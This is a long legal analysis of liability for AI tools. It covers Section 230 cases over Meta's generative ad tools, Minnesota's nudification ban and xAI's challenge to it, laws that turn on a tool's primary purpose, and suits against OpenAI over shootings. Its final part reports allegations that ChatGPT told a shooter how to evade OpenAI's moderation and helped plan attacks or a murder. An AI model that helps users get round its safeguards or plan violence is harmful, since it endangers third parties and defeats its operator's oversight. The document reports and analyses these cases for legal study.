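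Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the material. A post can therefore have more than one provider, and a website that helped to create it can't claim that it came entirely from someone else. Every website helps to some extent, even if it only supplies a text box, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) that a service loses protection only if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The site required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. It lost protection for those questions, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law, but kept it for what users wrote in a blank comments box.

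For example, the judges said that an editor who corrects the spelling in a user's defamatory message is still protected, but one who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that a man did not steal a painting is unprotected, because the edit created the defamation.

The defendant has to prove that Section 230 applies. At the start of a case the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so a plaintiff can usually get past Section 230 by pointing to a genuine dispute about who created the content. In August 2026, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held for the Ninth Circuit in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that a company refused this protection cannot appeal immediately. The company normally has to hand over documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before an appeals court will consider whether Section 230 protects it.

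### Forrest and the scam advertisements

In 2019 Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, learned that Facebook was running advertisements in which he appeared to endorse cryptocurrency schemes. He complained to the company for years and wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, according to law professor Eric Goldman's *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*. A California state court dismissed his suit in 2022, mainly because of Section 230. He amended it, and Meta moved it to federal court, where it went to Judge Casey Pitts, who now has Jane Doe's case against xAI.

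Forrest alleged that the scammers supplied only basic material and that Meta's software determined how the finished advertisements looked. The software allegedly combined images, video and text, and used generative AI to favour the versions people were most likely to respond to. In June 2024 Pitts refused to dismiss the case. He accepted that Forrest had not clearly explained how the tools worked, but found a factual dispute over whether they had contributed to the illegal parts of the advertisements.

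Forrest's claims for negligence and unauthorised use of his name and likeness could proceed, according to Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024). Pitts dismissed the others, including one for failing to warn users, but let Forrest amend some of them. Forrest said it was the first time Section 230 had failed to protect a social media company in an American civil case over its advertising business, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Must Face Australian Billionaire Forrest's U.S. Lawsuit* (2024).

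Goldman thinks that Pitts let a murky complaint proceed. He points to *Goddard v. Google* (2009), in which Section 230 protected Google even though it had made suggestions to advertisers running scams. The objection has some force, because a tool that only improves an advertisement's layout resembles an editor who corrects spelling. A layout that attracts more clicks makes a lie more profitable but does not create it. Forrest's case is much stronger if he can show that the software changed what the advertisements claimed.

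On 10 August 2026 Judge Pitts found that Meta had failed to preserve data showing how its tools altered the scam advertisements. He called this gross negligence but did not find that Meta had intended to cause harm, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The plaintiff may now have less to prove, because the court will assume that every change Meta's software created for an advertisement ran if the delivery records are incomplete. A voice-cloning company that expects a lawsuit faces the same risk if it deletes the prompts and recordings that show who supplied what.

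### Bouck and the penny stock

The investors in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a small Chinese company. They had clicked on advertisements in which well-known financial figures appeared to offer stock tips, and then joined WhatsApp groups run by fraudsters. According to the court, the share price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days in January 2025 and fell to 15 cents when the market learned that the fraudsters' associates were selling. The investors say they lost more than $300 million.

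The investors blamed three of Meta's advertising tools. One set the format and layout for each viewer, and another recombined pictures, text and sound that the advertiser had uploaded. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and alter images. The investors alleged that the fraudsters used these tools to run at least 86 versions of advertisements featuring Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist.

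On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 did not protect Meta at this stage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* reproduces much of his reasoning. He relied on a test by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about making 10% a week. The tool produced one and added a line inviting people to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written this without the user's prompt, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". The test shows that the tool can add a false promise, but not that it wrote the ones these investors saw, which they would have had to prove later.

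Seeborg let the investors pursue claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud. He dismissed their contract claims because Meta's terms put duties on users and did not promise to stop scams. He also dismissed a civil rights claim that the tools had targeted people by race or national origin, because the law forbids excluding customers and these customers had been sought out.

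In the most adventurous part of his ruling, Seeborg held that a jury could infer the specific knowledge that aiding and abetting requires, because the advertisements were "facially ridiculous" and had passed Meta's review. Meta answered that software had done the reviewing, but he did not accept this as an excuse, and added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer typed the request. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that this penalises Meta for using automated review when it could have had no review at all. On Seeborg's reasoning, a voice service might know about a ransom call as soon as the customer typed the script. But the script's purpose would be less obvious, since a frightened daughter's plea could also come from a crime drama, whereas Subramanian's advertisement promised free tips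 and returns of 30% to 40% a day.

The negligence ruling bears on Deborah Del Mastro's weakest point, the lack of a general duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Seeborg held that this rule did not bar the investors' claim, because the rule is meant to keep tort law out of contract disputes, and Meta's contract did not cover this conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts this, because the California Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to people who had no contract with each other, so Del Mastro could cite *Bouck* but shouldn't rely on it.

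On 11 June, eleven weeks after the investors' victory, Seeborg dismissed their case under a 1998 statute barring large class actions that use state law to sue over false statements connected with the sale of listed securities. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the advertisements, it had made such statements. The investors can still sue under federal securities law. Another judge dismissed two similar suits on the same ground in July, and those investors have appealed, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026). The statute would not affect a suit by someone who paid a ransom. Other judges can still follow the Section 230 ruling, but it is one trial judge's view of untested allegations.

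### Creator or contributor

The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue that Seeborg went further than he needed to. He could have held that Meta plausibly contributed to the fraudsters' advertisements, as Pitts had in *Forrest*. By describing the generated wording as Meta's own creation, he made it easier to argue that Meta itself committed the wrong. They also argue that the tool should be considered neutral because it works the same way whether or not the advertiser is honest.

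The distinction matters because direct liability for false advertising, as in copyright, may not require knowledge. A company can break the federal false advertising law without intending to deceive, but a plaintiff who accused a platform of contributing to someone else's false advertisement would have to show that the platform knew.

Baran and colleagues overstate the danger when they suggest that a plaintiff would then only need to show that the platform's tool generated the advertisement. Losing Section 230 protection only removes a defence, and the plaintiff still has to prove every part of some other claim. Plaintiffs under the false advertising law must have suffered a commercial injury, such as lost sales, so defrauded consumers can't use it. Seeborg let the fraud claim proceed as aiding and abetting, under which the fraudsters are the main wrongdoers.

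The concern is more serious in securities law. The Supreme Court held in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. The law professor Seth Oranburg argues in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026) that a platform whose AI assembles an investment advertisement may be its maker. Meta would answer that the advertiser decides whether to run it, but that answer is weaker where the software writes many versions and chooses which one each person sees. Even a maker is not automatically liable, because securities fraud also requires an intent to deceive or something close to it.

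### Content that came from somebody else

On the day of the *Bouck* ruling, Seeborg dismissed a suit by financial advisers whose names and photographs fraudsters had used in similar advertisements. The advisers alleged only that Meta's software had spread the advertisements to the most likely victims. Seeborg called this allegation "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2026). The fraudsters alone had chosen to use the advisers' likenesses and to invent their endorsements. According to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026), the advisers have since narrowed their case to impersonation inside WhatsApp groups, and Meta calls this a fatal concession.

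Google won a similar argument in late September 2026. A proposed class action accused it of falsely advertising its Play Store as safe when the store carried many apps for "pig butchering", a fraud in which scammers gain someone's trust over weeks and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. A California federal judge held that Section 230 barred the claims but gave the plaintiffs leave to amend, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs relied on Google's own promises of safety, but the harm came from apps that other people had written, and Google had not generated any part of them.

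Section 230 does not protect everything app stores do. In litigation over casino apps, a district court allowed claims that the stores had processed illegal payments, and the Ninth Circuit is considering the question, according to EPIC, a privacy group that supports the plaintiffs. Processing a payment is the store's own act, just as generating an image is the AI provider's own act.

### Who made the ransom call?

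Del Mastro's caller probably gave the cloning service a clip of her daughter and some words to say. If the service ran on its own servers, it would have little trouble meeting the first element of the Section 230 defence. A developer that only published a model for download would struggle to meet it, because it provides no service that gave the caller access to anything.

The second element is harder for the company. Del Mastro complains that it cloned a voice without checking consent, which it could have checked without reading the script. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive too fast, because the claim did not depend on anything the sons had published. The company would cite *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), in which the same court protected a dating app whose features had allegedly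 put a child in contact with adults who assaulted him. But Grindr's features carried messages between users, whereas a cloning service returns a new recording to the customer who ordered it.

On the third element, the company would argue that the customer supplied everything unlawful. He chose whose voice to use, typed the false plea and made the call, and the software would have read out harmless text in the same way. *Suddeth* is its best precedent, because Seeborg treated the choice to use a real person's likeness for a lie as the wrong. *Bouck* is also less damaging than it looks, because the tool in that case invented false promises that the user had not typed. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) suggests that *Bouck* can be read as still protecting text that a tool merely repeats from its user.

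Del Mastro would argue that Sarah's voice deceived her, not the words. If the caller had read the same words in his own voice, she would have known at once that he was not Sarah. The clip was a genuine recording, and the text was a few lines on a screen. The company's model produced the false part, which was Sarah's voice speaking those lines with pauses and sobbing, so on this view the company did much more than correct the spelling.

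Her argument is stronger for a claim about impersonation. The company's comparison with a neutral tool works for a word processor, which reproduces what its user typed, but a cloning model supplies what the fraudster lacks, the victim's voice. The answer changes if the claim is about the words themselves. If a man clones his own voice and has it accuse a neighbour of theft, both the voice and the accusation are his, so the service has added nothing unlawful.

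| Customer supplies | Service adds | Likely position under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| A finished fake recording | Storage and delivery | Protected |
| His own voice and a defamatory script | Speech in his own voice | Probably protected |
| A stranger's voice and a ransom script | The stranger's voice speaking the script | Disputed, but probably unprotected |
| A stranger's voice and a request for "something urgent" | The voice and the words | Very probably unprotected |

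These are predictions, since no appeals court has decided a case like the last two. They matter to people like Sarah, whose claim would rest mainly on state laws protecting a person's voice. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but the Ninth Circuit limits it to federal rights, so a California company that won on the third element would defeat her claim too. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that the exception also covers state rights of publicity. Sarah could pursue such a claim there even if the judge decided that the caller had made the recording.

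## Minnesota's nudification ban and other laws aimed at tool makers

Jane Doe has to persuade a court that old rules on defective products cover a chatbot that edits photographs. A legislature can avoid that problem by writing a rule for the tool itself. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* reports that in May 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban nudification technology outright, and that Texas and California have passed laws aimed at the operators of such services. Earlier deepfake laws mostly punished the people who made or shared the images.

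Three women testified at the first hearing in February. A man they had known and trusted had nudified pictures of all three. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and used pictures of more than 80 other women. The House passed the bill 132–1 and the Senate 65–0.

### What H.F. 1606 prohibits

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users nudify an image or video with it, or from doing so on a user's behalf. A separate clause forbids anyone to advertise or promote a service that does either.

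An image counts as nudified if it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, and is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to the person depicted. The act takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's sexual assault law. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* points out that this definition includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so a picture of someone in swimwear may qualify.

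The act exempts only services that require a user's "technical skill", which it defines as a human creator's substantial and individual skill and judgment in shaping the output. Painting a nude body onto a photograph in an image editor probably requires that skill, but typing a sentence does not. Installing a downloadable model can be difficult, but that difficulty probably doesn't count because the definition concerns control over the picture.

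A plaintiff does not have to prove that the company intended the image, knew about it or was careless. The act contains no defence for a company with good safeguards, and no exception for images that a person agreed to or made of herself. xAI calls this strict liability, and the state did not dispute the description when it defended the act in court. Only the word "allow" might leave room for argument. A company could argue that it did not allow an image that its filter was built to block and that a user got only through an elaborate trick. A court might accept that, but a company whose filter missed an ordinary request would have much more trouble.

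The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. If a Minnesotan did what the Wyoming stepfather allegedly did with Grok, and a court counted each of the 7,000 images as a separate use, the maximum penalty would be $3.5 billion. The act sets no minimum, so a court could impose far less.

The person depicted can also sue for up to three times her actual damages, including damages for mental anguish, as well as punitive damages and her lawyers' fees. Allowing damages for mental anguish removes the difficulty Doe faces in product liability, where courts hesitate to compensate distress without physical injury. A victim who lives in Minnesota can sue in her own county, though the Constitution still limits a state court's power over out-of-state companies. The act applies only to claims that arose on or after 1 August 2026, so it does not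 cover claims from the Grok episode of the previous winter.

The act does not change Section 230. That probably matters little to xAI, whose own model generates the picture, but it could matter to a social network that runs ads for a nudification app. The act's clause on promotion seems to cover the network, but the network could argue that Section 230 protects it because the app's maker wrote the ads.

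### From the July lawsuit to the October order

xAI sued the Attorney General, Keith Ellison, on 27 July and asked for emergency relief two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July. Frank (2026), in *Order*, noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law and had filed its motion only three days before the law took effect.

xAI then sought a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement until the case ended. A company asking for one must show, among other things, that it will probably win and that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot later repair. The state answered that xAI's only losses were financial and that xAI could adjust its tool. It also cited *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), in which the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states,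 reversed an injunction because the trial judge had presumed irreparable harm from the plaintiffs' free speech claim.

Frank refused the injunction on 4 September. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm" and reports that he found the public interest heavily favoured the state. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional, but he called those issues complex and said he would address them soon because the state had asked him to dismiss the suit.

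xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction that put the law on hold during the appeal, as Reuters reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS Minnesota's account in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the appeal since.

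Judges weighing such a request normally consider who is likely to win, so the order is some sign that they took xAI's arguments seriously. It is weak evidence of how they will rule, since they may just have disagreed with Frank about the delay. The order may also give xAI limited protection, because Ellison is the only defendant and an injunction against him would not ordinarily stop a victim from suing under the act.

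### Whether the act regulates speech or a tool

xAI argues that the act restricts speech because of its content, since a picture breaks the law only if it shows particular parts of the body. If that is right, the state has to pass strict scrutiny, which means proving that the act is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The state's answer, in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), is that the act regulates conduct, namely whether a tool may have a certain feature. On that view the state needs at most to pass intermediate scrutiny. It would have to show that the act serves a substantial interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

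The state relies heavily on cases about copyright law's ban on tools for breaking digital locks. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that decrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program made a computer do. In *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), another appeals court compared trafficking in such tools to selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops, which has little to do with reading the books.

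The comparison does not fit very well. A lock pick opens a bookshop whatever books are inside, whereas H.F. 1606 applies only if the finished picture shows certain things. The state itself argues that the picture injures a woman's dignity as soon as the tool makes it. Its better argument is that the Supreme Court has allowed rules that require officials to look at speech. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court treated a rule as content-neutral even though officials had to read a billboard to apply it. But they only had to check whether the billboard advertised something on the same site, which depends much less on the content than checking whether a picture shows a breast.

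The state also argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because users create the images. xAI could raise its users' rights, but the state argues that it would represent them poorly, since xAI's own policy forbids nudification and the company sues people who get round its filters. xAI told the court that Grok's pictures are images "that users create", which would help with a Section 230 defence in California but weakens any claim that the pictures are xAI's own expression. The state's argument also has limits, because a ban on cameras would restrict speech even though camera makers say nothing themselves, and someone has to be able to challenge such a ban.

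### Shirtless governors and the problem of breadth

xAI is asking the court to strike down the whole act before anyone has enforced it. To succeed on free speech grounds, it has to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the legitimate ones. The legitimate ones are numerous. The First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children or obscenity, and Minnesota's highest court has upheld a ban on sharing intimate images without consent. The state pointed out that xAI had itself reported suspending about 50,000 accounts and sending more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2026, and had offered no comparable figure for lawful images that the act would block.

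xAI's examples of lawful images include men without shirts, people in swimwear, and a picture of two heavyset politicians, the Illinois governor J.D. Pritzker and the former New Jersey governor Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The state replied that the act exempts parody, because nobody would take such a picture for fact. That reading is doubtful. The act does not require anyone to believe that the governors wrestled. It requires a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person shown, and a realistic bare chest under Pritzker's face might well pass that test.

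The state's second answer is that a satirist can still make the picture with ordinary editing software. *Green* supports this, since the court was not persuaded that a teacher needed to decrypt a DVD for a lesson when she could play it and fast-forward. The state makes the same argument about consenting adults, who can take nude pictures of themselves. That works for most people, but a woman deciding on breast reconstruction might want a realistic picture of the likely result, which no camera can take.

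The lack of any fault requirement may be the act's weakest point. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would sell only what they had read, and the public would lose lawful books. An image company facing $500,000 for each failure has a similar reason to refuse lawful requests. Minnesota could distinguish the case because xAI's software makes the pictures, whereas a bookseller does not write the books, and because the act imposes a civil penalty rather than a jail sentence. The state replied that xAI clearly knows how to detect and count unlawful uses. That shows xAI knew about the problem in general, but it doesn't justify treating a company that knows nothing and takes great care the same way.

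On 18 August the US Justice Department filed a statement that took no side on the injunction but criticised the act's breadth. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reports that the department mainly compared the act with federal law on intimate images, which requires knowledge, exempts matters of public concern and covers images of adults only if they did not consent. H.F. 1606 has none of these limits. The department's example was a generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota's act could cover and federal law would not. It also argued that differing state rules could slow the AI industry.

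The comparison is fair on breadth, but it does less to show that federal law makes the act unnecessary. The Take It Down Act covers publishing and removing images, and does not cover tools that make them privately. The state argued that after-the-fact remedies require someone to find the image, and that more than half of victims do not know who made it. It quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Grokster* that suing the distributor may be the only practical course when there are too many infringers to pursue individually. But the Court required proof that the distributor had encouraged the infringement, and H.F. 1606 requires no comparable proof.

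Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, told MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) that Minnesota's case is probably stronger than California's defence of its election deepfake laws. That seems right, because political speech has the strongest protection and fake nudes of private people have very little. A court could also save much of the act by reading "intimate part" narrowly. The state suggested asking the Minnesota Supreme Court what the term means.

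### What happened to Grok in Minnesota

xAI had already changed its product by the time Frank ruled. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company said it had disabled nudification for users in the state, had added location-based controls, and was moderating over 10% more of the image-editing prompts from Minnesota.

This is good evidence that a specific rule with a large penalty can change a design within weeks. xAI's policy already prohibited nudifying real people everywhere, but the company added restrictions only in Minnesota. The figures come from xAI, though, and they don't show how many of the extra refusals were lawful requests. A 10% increase in moderation could mean that the filter caught more abuse, or that it blocked lawful edits such as parents retouching family beach photos. xAI would need to sample the refused prompts to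 find out, and it has a motive to publish the result only if it shows overblocking.

The change could also help Doe. According to the state, xAI admitted that it can switch the feature off selectively, which makes it harder for xAI to claim in California that no safer design was feasible. The bill's Senate sponsor, Erin Maye Quade, has described the act as simply requiring services to turn the function off, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over nation's first AI 'nudification' law*. That understates a company's duty, because a company that has turned the feature off is still liable if a user finds a way to turn it on.

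### Laws that depend on a tool's main purpose

Tennessee took a different approach in its ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects people's voices and likenesses. The act makes people liable for publishing an unauthorised imitation and for supplying a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. The NO FAKES bill, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar federal right and cover products and services "primarily designed" to make unauthorised digital replicas of one or more "specifically identified" individuals. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

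Both borrow from copyright's 1998 ban on circumvention devices, the tools that break digital locks on films and software. That ban makes a device illegal if it is "primarily designed or produced" for circumvention, has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" otherwise, or is marketed by its maker for circumvention. The NO FAKES bill copies all three tests. The second is stricter on makers than the rule that protected Sony's Betamax. Sony needed only to show that its machine was capable of substantial lawful use, whereas the maker of a DVD decrypter can lose even if some buyers only want to watch their own discs. The second test also resembles the "tailored to infringement" ground in *Cox*, which uses similar words.

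These tests produce quite different results from Minnesota's rule when applied to generative tools. The table shows the likely position of five hypothetical tools, assuming that the people imitated have not consented.

| Tool | H.F. 1606 | ELVIS Act | NO FAKES bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app that only undresses people in photographs | Covers it | Probably covers it | Uncertain: the app works on anybody |
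| A general image generator whose filter sometimes fails | Covers each failure | Misses it | Misses it |
| An app with a menu of film stars' cloned voices | Misses it: no images | Covers it | Covers it |
| An app that clones the voice on any voicemail greeting | Misses it | Probably covers it | Uncertain: the app works on anybody |
| A dubbing tool whose staff ignore complaints | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

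A purpose test lets honest makers of general tools know in advance that they are not covered. Its weakness is that it also excludes Grok, a general tool whose many users made the abuse so extensive. Under a purpose test, a company with millions of lawful customers can leave out a cheap filter and face no liability for the abuse that follows.

A maker could also try to disguise a tool's purpose, for example by adding a background remover and a few colour filters to an undressing app and calling it a photo editor. Because Tennessee's law uses the word "function", a plaintiff can ask what customers actually use the app for. If the company's records show that 95% of the edits remove clothes, the other features will not protect it from liability. For the same reason, adding a button for cloning one's own voice would not protect the maker of the voicemail-cloning app described earlier. Advertisements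 are useful evidence too. Minnesota's legislators heard that some services had advertised with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want".

None of the three would help Deborah Del Mastro. H.F. 1606 does not cover voices, and the other two protect the person imitated, not the person deceived. Her daughter might have a claim under a law like Tennessee's, but only if the caller had used a tool built mainly for unauthorised cloning. An ordinary commercial service with a tick-box for consent would not be liable.

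The EU and Britain have drafted their own bans, which differ in scope in much the same way. In January 2026, after the Grok images, the British government said it would use its Crime and Policing Bill to make supplying tools designed for nudification a criminal offence. An offence limited to such tools would cover undressing apps, but prosecutors would struggle to apply it to a general chatbot. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member governments agreed on a broader ban under the AI Act, with compliance required by 2 December. It covers systems built to make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material, and also systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent such material. The developer of a chatbot like Grok would therefore have to defend its safeguards in the EU, but it would not be liable merely because one image got through.

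### A flat duty or reasonable care

Minnesota's rule is easier for the person depicted to use than negligence law. She doesn't need an expert to design a better filter or the company's internal records to prove that it was careless. To prove causation, she only has to show that the service made the image. A company could defeat a negligence claim by arguing that the abuser would have used a different tool, but that argument seems to fail against a statute that forbids the act itself. It might still reduce her damages. The company also knows exactly what result it has to prevent.

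The drawback is that a company gains nothing legally from being careful if one image still gets through. Suppose that each lawful request a filter refuses costs the user $5, and that each abusive image does $5,000 of harm. A jury applying a reasonable-care standard would accept a stricter filter if it refused fewer than 1,000 extra lawful requests for each abusive image it stopped. A company facing the full $500,000 penalty would be willing to refuse up to 100,000 per image, and more if it ignored the users' losses and counted only its own lost sales. The Attorney General need not seek the maximum, but a cautious company would plan for it. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for potential litigation losses over Grok's images and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. A thousand maximum penalties would total $500 million.

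A flat duty can amount to a ban on publishing open weights, because developers cannot fix them after release. Stability AI could comply only by not publishing its weights or by first removing the ability to nudify images so thoroughly that restoring it would take real skill. Whether the act covers Stability AI depends on whether a developer still "owns or controls" software after someone downloads it. A plaintiff would argue that Stability AI controlled the download page, and the act does mention downloads.

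At the August hearing xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, suggested that the act would be acceptable to the company if Minnesota limited it to images made without consent, limited it to distributed images, or added a safe harbour for platforms that act in good faith. Limiting it to distributed images would exclude many of the people the legislature wanted to protect. South Carolina Roe's pictures never appeared on X, and Guistolise, who doesn't know where hers are, might be unable to prove that anyone else had seen them.

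A consent exception is easier to defend, but the company would need a way to verify consent. If ticking a box were enough, users could easily get around the act. A live check, like those some voice-cloning services use, would work better because the person in the photograph could approve the edit on camera. Few companies would bother to build one, so most would go on refusing these requests, and the woman planning surgery would depend on a specialist medical service.

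A safe harbour based on good faith alone would protect a company with a sincere policy and a poor filter. The EU's phrase, "reasonable safety measures", is more useful because a court can test measures. Minnesota could also keep its strict rule but give companies a defence if they prove that their safeguards were reasonable. The victim would then need to pay for an expert only if the company raised the defence, and the company would have to produce its records of how often its filter failed. There is a good argument for denying this defence when the output is sexual images of children, in which hardly anyone has a lawful interest, at least if the company runs the model on its own servers.

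Nudification suits a flat rule better than most misuse, because most of the unwanted output is recognisable from the picture and few people have a good reason to want it. Voice cloning has neither feature, because a ransom plea can sound like a radio play and most people who clone a voice do so lawfully. A Minnesota-style rule against realistically cloning a voice without the speaker's consent would make a dubbing studio liable even if its staff were fooled by a forged consent form. Requiring the studio to check consent properly would catch most of the same fraud and let the studio stay in business.

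## General-purpose models and how far the reasoning extends

A general-purpose model performs many kinds of task. People use OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to write software, ask about symptoms and chat for company, so a court learns very little by asking what it is for. It has commercially significant lawful uses, and OpenAI doesn't advertise it to criminals, so a rule like the one in *Cox* would clear the company of secondary liability. The suits against OpenAI therefore depend mostly on negligence and product liability. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company faced more than 50 suits over harm to consumers by early September 2026, 30 of them newly filed over a school shooting in Canada.

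### Users who were harmed and strangers who were harmed

Some of the suits concern users who harmed themselves. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI answered that his misuse of the chatbot had caused or contributed to his death. OpenAI's terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards.

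Misuse usually defeats a product claim only if the maker could not have foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable, the claim survives, though a jury may reduce the damages to reflect the user's share of the fault. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen a teenager lying about his age or confiding in a chatbot.

The misuse defence does not work the same way against people whom a user attacked, because they agreed to no terms and misused nothing. OpenAI can still blame the attacker, but it must then argue that his crime was an intervening act. These plaintiffs also have an advantage over Deborah Del Mastro, because they or their relatives suffered physical injuries and not just financial loss. Their claims are still difficult because American courts seldom require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime.

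On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, repeats earlier findings by American newspapers and magazines that OpenAI flagged and banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described scenes of gun violence. OpenAI employees discussed whether to tell the police and decided not to. ChatGPT had reportedly told her how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make guns with a 3D printer. Victims, their families and the Province of British Columbia have sued, and the victims and families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

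A second group of suits concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. A survivor filed her own federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In a third case, Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes allegations that the chatbot fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him and escaping punishment.

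### Whether OpenAI had to warn anyone

OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argues in its motion, which became public on 7 December, that the law does not treat a chatbot company like a psychotherapist, who may have to warn someone when a patient threatens a particular person. The comparison comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later did. The California Supreme Court held that the special relationship between therapist and patient required the therapist to take reasonable care to protect her.

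The comparison favours OpenAI in some ways. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge danger and sees a limited number of people. OpenAI had an account and some text, and nothing reported so far shows that Van Rootselaar named a victim. But OpenAI had already taken the first step a therapist would take, because its staff had read the conversations and thought them serious enough to close the account. The families can argue that a company that chooses to monitor for violence, and finds it, should act on it with reasonable care. This could discourage companies from monitoring, so a court that accepted the argument would have to make them at least as liable for deliberate ignorance.

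The plaintiffs can also make a claim that doesn't depend on a duty to warn. The rule that people have no duty to protect strangers covers those who merely fail to stop a crime. If ChatGPT told a would-be killer how to hide her plans, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's product made the danger worse, and ordinary negligence law requires care not to do that. OpenAI could win on its failure to call the police and still be liable for what ChatGPT wrote.

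On that second theory, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively and says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These counts do not settle much without the number of dangerous requests that ChatGPT answered. If it had refused 98% of them, 1,800 refusals would mean that it answered about 37. The refusals could also hurt OpenAI, because a user refused 1,800 times is much easier to pick out than one refused twice.

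The plaintiffs say that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI answers that Van Rootselaar complained about the new version after a run of cautious replies, said she would switch to another AI tool, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If OpenAI is right, this weakens the claim about the updates and suggests that she could have used another tool. It also means that she was still using ChatGPT months after the June ban.

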